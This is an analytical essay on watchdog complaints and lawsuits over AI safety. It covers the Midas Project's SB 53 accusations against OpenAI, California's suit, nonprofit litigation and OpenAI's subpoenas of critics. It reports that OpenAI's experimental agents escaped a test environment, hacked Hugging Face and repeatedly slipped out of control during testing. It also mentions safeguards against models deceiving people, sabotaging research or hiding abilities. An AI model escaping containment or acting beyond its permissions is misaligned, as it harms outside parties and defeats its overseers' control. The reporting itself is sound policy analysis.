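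Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The group said the framework required special safeguards for a model with this rating, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. The safeguards were meant to keep a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

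OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only when a model had both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It had explained this interpretation in the safety report released with the model. It also said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

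The two interpretations required different evidence. If the "high" rating was enough, the Midas Project needed to show only that the safeguards were missing. If autonomy was also necessary, OpenAI's defence depended on its tests. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and it relied on proxy tests of related abilities. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release.

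Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, also rejected OpenAI's explanation. He wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of developers.

OpenAI's interpretation is hard to accept if the framework stated the cyber requirement without an autonomy condition. Explaining the condition in a model's safety report would not by itself change the framework. But if the framework's text is ambiguous, OpenAI has a reasonable defence, and the proxy tests matter more.

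The Midas Project appears to have made a public allegation rather than filed a formal complaint. Nolan described the group's arguments and what might happen if the state opened an investigation, but mentioned no filing with the attorney general. The group may have submitted a complaint privately. Bonta can investigate without one, and his office would neither confirm nor deny an inquiry, saying only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI.

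### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta did sue OpenAI nine months later, after a much more serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the state, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face.

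Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). His office was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law.

On 16 November he sued OpenAI's nonprofit and its company in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while telling the public that its tests were under strict control. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of the escape in the preceding weeks. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times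 during testing.

Bonta also accused OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The state said the company had answered its subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and had refused to give details of every incident it knew about. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) gave this accusation as much prominence as the hacking.

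The state sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which lets officials act against conditions that harm a community. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. He is also seeking civil penalties.

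OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that since the incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

SB 53 is not one of the two laws named in the complaint's caption. Neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex appears in the complaint's opening account of the case or in Boone's and CyberScoop's reports. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, which resembles the Midas Project's accusation, but he links the failure to the July attack. SB 53 could still become relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff use a violation of another law as proof of an unlawful practice.

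Bonta had practical reasons to choose the broader laws. SB 53's main sanction is a fine, while the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law let a judge order a company to change its practices. The state can also use them to challenge OpenAI's public assurances and the harm to outsiders without first settling how to interpret the Preparedness Framework.

### Four nonprofits go to court themselves

Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed their own case in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to the Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026).

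In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the groups cited the July attack, later incidents involving other companies' models, and warnings by the companies' own executives that AI could cause a catastrophe. They argued that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. One of the groups' lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, had spoken for Not for Private Gain during the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring.

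The groups could sue because the Unfair Competition Law, unlike SB 53's penalty provisions, allows private lawsuits. A private plaintiff must have suffered an actual injury and lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted staff time or other resources to counter a practice that threatened its mission. Money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count. The four groups would still have to prove such a loss.

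The nonprofits can also seek fewer remedies than the state. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs can seek court orders and the return of money or property they lost, but only public officials can collect civil penalties. Yet the order the nonprofits want is more sweeping than the changes Bonta is seeking. He can rely on a particular attack and on OpenAI's statements about its tests, while they must persuade a judge that developing new frontier models is itself unlawful or unfair, at five companies with different safety records.

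## The case for filing complaints and the objections to it

A lawsuit like the four nonprofits' requires lawyers and proof of a loss. A complaint requires neither, so a group as small as the Midas Project can file one. The argument that complaints make AI safer has four premises:

1. Existing law already forbids some conduct that bears on AI safety.
2. Outsiders can document a breach from public evidence.
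3. A public authority has the power and the will to act.
4. Action, or the prospect of it, makes the company safer.

Enforcement reduces risk only if all four conditions hold. If each had an independent 50% chance, a complaint would succeed about one time in 16. Those odds could still justify spending less than an hour on a form, but the research behind it takes far longer, and the target may retaliate.

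### What the law forbids and what outsiders can prove

SB 53 is the clearest example of a law that forbids unsafe conduct, because a developer violates the law if it ignores its own safety framework. The duty is modest, though. Johnston told Fortune (2026) that a company basically has to adopt a voluntary safety plan and be honest about it. Charity law is less directly related to safety, because it affects who controls OpenAI and whose interests the directors serve, but not how the company tests a model. The tax rules on insiders' benefits are even less related to safety.

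How much outsiders can prove depends on the kind of breach. In September 2026 the Midas Project again accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for "loss of control" dangers. Anyone can check whether a company has published a document. The earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was harder to settle because it depended on a contested rule and on OpenAI's own tests.

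Public records show much less about what happens inside a company. For example, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of its agents' escape in the weeks before the July attack. A watchdog could not have learned this from a published framework.

### Whether authorities act, and whether that helps

State attorneys general are willing to sue OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight of them, from states including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against the company on 14 October 2026. Many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta, which had reached a settlement in August over teenagers' use of social media. Officials who act on harm to consumers may be slower to act on a broken safety promise that has not yet hurt anyone. The IRS's willingness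 to act is harder to judge because it keeps examinations confidential.

The weakest premise is that enforcement makes AI safer. The best example so far is the October 2025 restructuring terms, which let a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit stop the release of a model. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. The terms may have prevented other harm, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI delayed a release or made it safer because the committee existed.

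### How a complaint can work without enforcement

A complaint can also have an effect even if the authority never acts on it. It gives journalists a dated document with specific allegations and gives officials a record they can return to. If the IRS examines OpenAI's 2025 return in 2027, for example, its staff could still use the Midas Project's evidence.

Complaints can also add pressure to reviews already under way. In July 2025, California and Delaware were still deciding whether to allow OpenAI's restructuring. The IRS was very unlikely to finish an examination before they decided, so the filing makes more sense as an attempt to influence the wider debate than to get a quick audit. Johnston's explanation at the time fits this. According to TechStory, he said OpenAI had admitted making restructuring decisions on behalf of investors, and he worried that society would wait too long to act.

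Any such pressure was indirect. Bonta's office had already said that the nonprofit's federal tax exemption was a matter for the IRS, so it had little reason to treat the complaint as evidence in its own review.

### Lessons from animal-welfare campaigns

Johnston worked in animal advocacy before founding the Midas Project. In Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)* (2025), a November podcast interview, he discussed using the tactics of animal-rights watchdogs against AI companies. He argued that transparency is crucial while technical solutions to AI safety remain hard to find, and that public pressure can work against much larger companies.

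Campaigns for cage-free eggs are the main precedent. Campaigners reasoned that persuading a dozen executives was easier than persuading ten million shoppers. They approached companies privately first, then publicly criticized those that refused. The cage-free share of US hens rose from about 5% in 2015 to more than a third by the early 2020s. Campaigners credit much of the rise to company pledges, although state laws against cages also contributed.

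Johnston wrote in an online forum post that these campaigns use public awareness and a company's reputation to change its incentives. He also warned that changing the right incentives is harder than it seems.

AI is a harder subject for this kind of campaign. An auditor can check a cage-free pledge by visiting a farm, but experts disagree about what makes a model safe. OpenAI is also a much larger target than the Midas Project first had in mind. When the group chose Cognition, which makes an AI coding agent, for an early campaign, Johnston said that bigger companies probably take more resources to beat and that Cognition was too small to ignore the criticism. A regulator can make up for some of that difference in size, because OpenAI has to respond to a state subpoena but can ignore a watchdog's letter.

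### Objections to the tactic

Except where a critic is named, the objections here are the author's analysis.

Compliance with tax and charity law is a poor proxy for safety. A company could pay its directors fairly, give its charity full value and still release a dangerous model. Complaints about conflicts of interest may only lead it to spend more on lawyers and keep better board minutes. The reply is that who controls a company affects safety when caution would cost money, and charity law helps decide who that is. This reply is good for complaints to attorneys general, who can bargain over governance, but weak for complaints to the IRS, whose penalties would leave OpenAI's governance unchanged.

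SB 53 complaints avoid this problem, but because the law punishes broken promises, a company that fears complaints has a reason to promise less. Johnston's warning about incentives applies here too. A watchdog can partly offset the effect by criticising vague frameworks as strongly as it criticises violations of strict ones.

Some complaints may serve mainly to attract publicity. The publicity is immediate, while the IRS does not tell complainants what it decides, and readers can mistake a filing for an official inquiry. In the headline of Singh's article on the Midas Project's complaint, OpenAI "Faces IRS Scrutiny", although the IRS had not announced any. Seeking publicity is a normal part of advocacy, and OpenAI gets far more publicity than the Midas Project does. But a group that publicises a complaint should make clear that anyone can file one and that the agency may do nothing.

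Weak allegations can also damage a group's credibility. The IRS complaint raised reasonable questions about Altman's investments, but it also cited a possible share grant that had not happened and made a claim about NextGenAI that had little support in the nonprofit's accounts. A reader who checked the weakest allegation first might have dismissed the rest. Outsiders cannot see private contracts, so they will sometimes have to raise suspicions they cannot prove, but they can still separate what they have documented from what they want the agency to find out. The Midas Project does not seem to have lost much credibility with journalists, since Fortune covered both of its later SB 53 accusations.

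Advocates also have reasons to be wary of tax enforcement. The Midas Project is a nonprofit, and OpenAI's supporters could file the same form against it. In 2025 President Trump publicly called for Harvard University to lose its tax exemption, despite the ban on White House interference in examinations. Losing an exemption would do more damage to a small group that depends on donations than to OpenAI's nonprofit, which barely needs them. Outsiders may also have to sue the IRS for records, as the advocacy group Protect Democracy (2026) did under the Freedom of Information Act. One more filing adds little to the danger to advocates, since the IRS can revoke exemptions whether or not AI safety groups file complaints, but a campaign that treated revocation as an ordinary way to punish opponents would add more.

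Another objection, made by OpenAI's executives, is that such campaigns can help the company's competitors. Musk, who owns the rival developer xAI, stood to gain from any delay to OpenAI's restructuring. An allegation can be true even if a competitor benefits from it, but the tactic does favour some companies, because an IRS complaint can't reach a rival that has equally dangerous models but no charity in its structure. Complaints under SB 53 are fairer in this respect because the law covers every large developer.

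### The OpenAI subpoenas

OpenAI pursued its suspicions about competitors through Musk's lawsuit. In counterclaims filed in April, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of setting out to take the company down. It then subpoenaed documents from several of its nonprofit critics, who were not parties to the lawsuit. The subpoenas did not accuse them of wrongdoing.

On the evening of 19 August 2025, 40 days after the IRS complaint, a man came to Johnston's home in Oklahoma with legal papers while Johnston was in California. Johnston later received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one addressed to him and one to the Midas Project, according to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

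OpenAI wanted to know about any links to Musk or Meta, but it also asked for much more. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, described the other demands after OpenAI published the subpoena to Johnston. They included:

- all of the Midas Project's funding sources
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any actual or possible change to it
- all documents about potential investments in OpenAI by for-profit companies

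The wording was broad enough to cover the group's work on its IRS complaint and confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees for *The OpenAI Files*. Johnston said that in practice OpenAI was asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said in October that after Musk sued, several organisations, some of them "suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old and had never spoken to Musk or taken his money (Landymore, *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*). The group had also criticised Musk's company xAI more harshly than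 OpenAI. It had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year, which Johnston said would have been very little for a group backed by Musk.

Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later collaborated with several of the subpoenaed groups, argued that the Musk lawsuit gave OpenAI a reason to ask about Musk's money but did not explain why it needed the names of all other donors. He added that the Midas Project had not filed a brief in Musk's case, unlike Encode, another subpoenaed nonprofit. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding was relevant to the lawsuit at all. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that the requests may have been less deliberate, the result of OpenAI hiring aggressive lawyers and failing to supervise them.

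The subpoenas do not prove that OpenAI was retaliating for the IRS complaint. At least seven nonprofits received them, including the San Francisco Foundation, and according to Page, the recipients he knew of had all joined campaigns against the restructuring. OpenAI could have been responding to those campaigns in general, whether to intimidate critics or to look for funding from Musk.

Johnston still had to find a lawyer for The Midas Project, and when he later tried to buy legal insurance for the group, every insurer turned him down. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Encode had free legal help, which saved its three-person staff thousands of dollars or more. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said the subpoenas also took attention away from the restructuring, and called them "a bit of a distraction technique".

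OpenAI suffered some damage too. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". In August, a judge in the Musk case had said that the court was reconsidering its decision to allow part of OpenAI's evidence-gathering after seeing how much the company was asking for.

By October 2025 Johnston had not given OpenAI everything it wanted, because he had been advised that the requests were unreasonable. That month, Kwon said in a statement about Encode that discovery, the evidence-gathering stage, was closed. Musk lost the case in 2026. There is no public sign that a court ever forced the Midas Project to produce the documents.

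### Did a complaint cause what followed?

When a regulator acts after a complaint, it may have been planning to act anyway. Four questions help to separate cause from coincidence:

- Did the action follow soon afterwards, and was it not already under way?
- Did the complaint contain information that the regulator lacked?
- Did the regulator acknowledge the complaint or use its evidence?
- Could something else explain the action?

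| Complaint or accusation | Later event | Evidence of influence | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition's petition to Bonta, April 2025 | OpenAI keeps the nonprofit in control, May 2025 | 26 days apart; OpenAI credited civic leaders and both attorneys general | The states' own reviews; Musk's lawsuit |
| IRS complaint, July 2025 | State terms for the restructuring, October 2025 | Under four months apart; no known acknowledgement | Reviews already under way; earlier letters; deaths after heavy use of ChatGPT |
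| IRS complaint, July 2025 | House Oversight Committee inquiry, May 2026 | Same subject; no mention of the complaint | Press reports; disclosures in Musk's lawsuit |
| SB 53 accusation, February 2026 | California's lawsuit, November 2026 | Both concern OpenAI's failure to follow its own policies | The attack on Hugging Face |

The evidence is strongest for the petition, which the San Francisco Foundation hosts. When OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, it said it had listened to civic leaders and talked with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI did not single out the petition, and the coalition behind it was part of a larger movement. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, the EyesOnOpenAI campaign began to form after Altman's brief dismissal in 2023 and grew to more than 60 organisations. It is fair to conclude that pressure from civil society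 helped change OpenAI's plan, but that no single document was decisive.

The IRS complaint does badly on this test because it was based mainly on public records, and the attorneys general had been receiving letters about the same restructuring for 18 months.

Officials can act quickly without a watchdog's help, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters reported the incident on 24 July 2026, and several states sent OpenAI a letter about it on 4 August. The letter cited press coverage and Hugging Face's interim report of more than 17,000 actions by OpenAI's agent (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

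### Complaints to other regulators

An earlier complaint about OpenAI raised the same problem of cause and effect. In March 2023 the research and advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, to investigate the company and halt further commercial releases of GPT-4, then its newest model. The group called GPT-4 biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety, based partly on OpenAI's published account of the model's risks.

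In July 2023 The Washington Post reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records. The agency wanted to know whether the company had mishandled personal data or harmed people's reputations through false statements by its chatbot. The timing and some of the subject matter fit the complaint. But the FTC also asked about a software bug that had exposed some ChatGPT users' data that March, and the bug gave it a reason to investigate apart from the complaint.

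The complaint did not achieve its main aim. GPT-4 stayed on sale, and OpenAI later released more powerful models. In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration, so that they would not unduly burden AI innovation. By then the FTC's inquiry had led to no public enforcement case against OpenAI.

In May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center, an election-law nonprofit, filed an election-finance complaint about political committees that the AI industry funds. This complaint had a different purpose, and its link to safety is indirect, since campaign money can affect AI companies' conduct only by influencing who writes the laws.

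Federal election law gives complainants more power than tax law does. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) must notify the people a complaint accuses, and if it dismisses the complaint or fails to act within 120 days, the complainant can ask a federal court for review. Standing is also easier to establish. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let a group of voters challenge the dismissal of their complaint because they had been denied information that the law might entitle them to. A court can therefore push the FEC to reconsider a complaint, while the IRS can ignore one indefinitely. But the FEC needs four votes to open an investigation, and departures in 2025 left it with fewer than four members.
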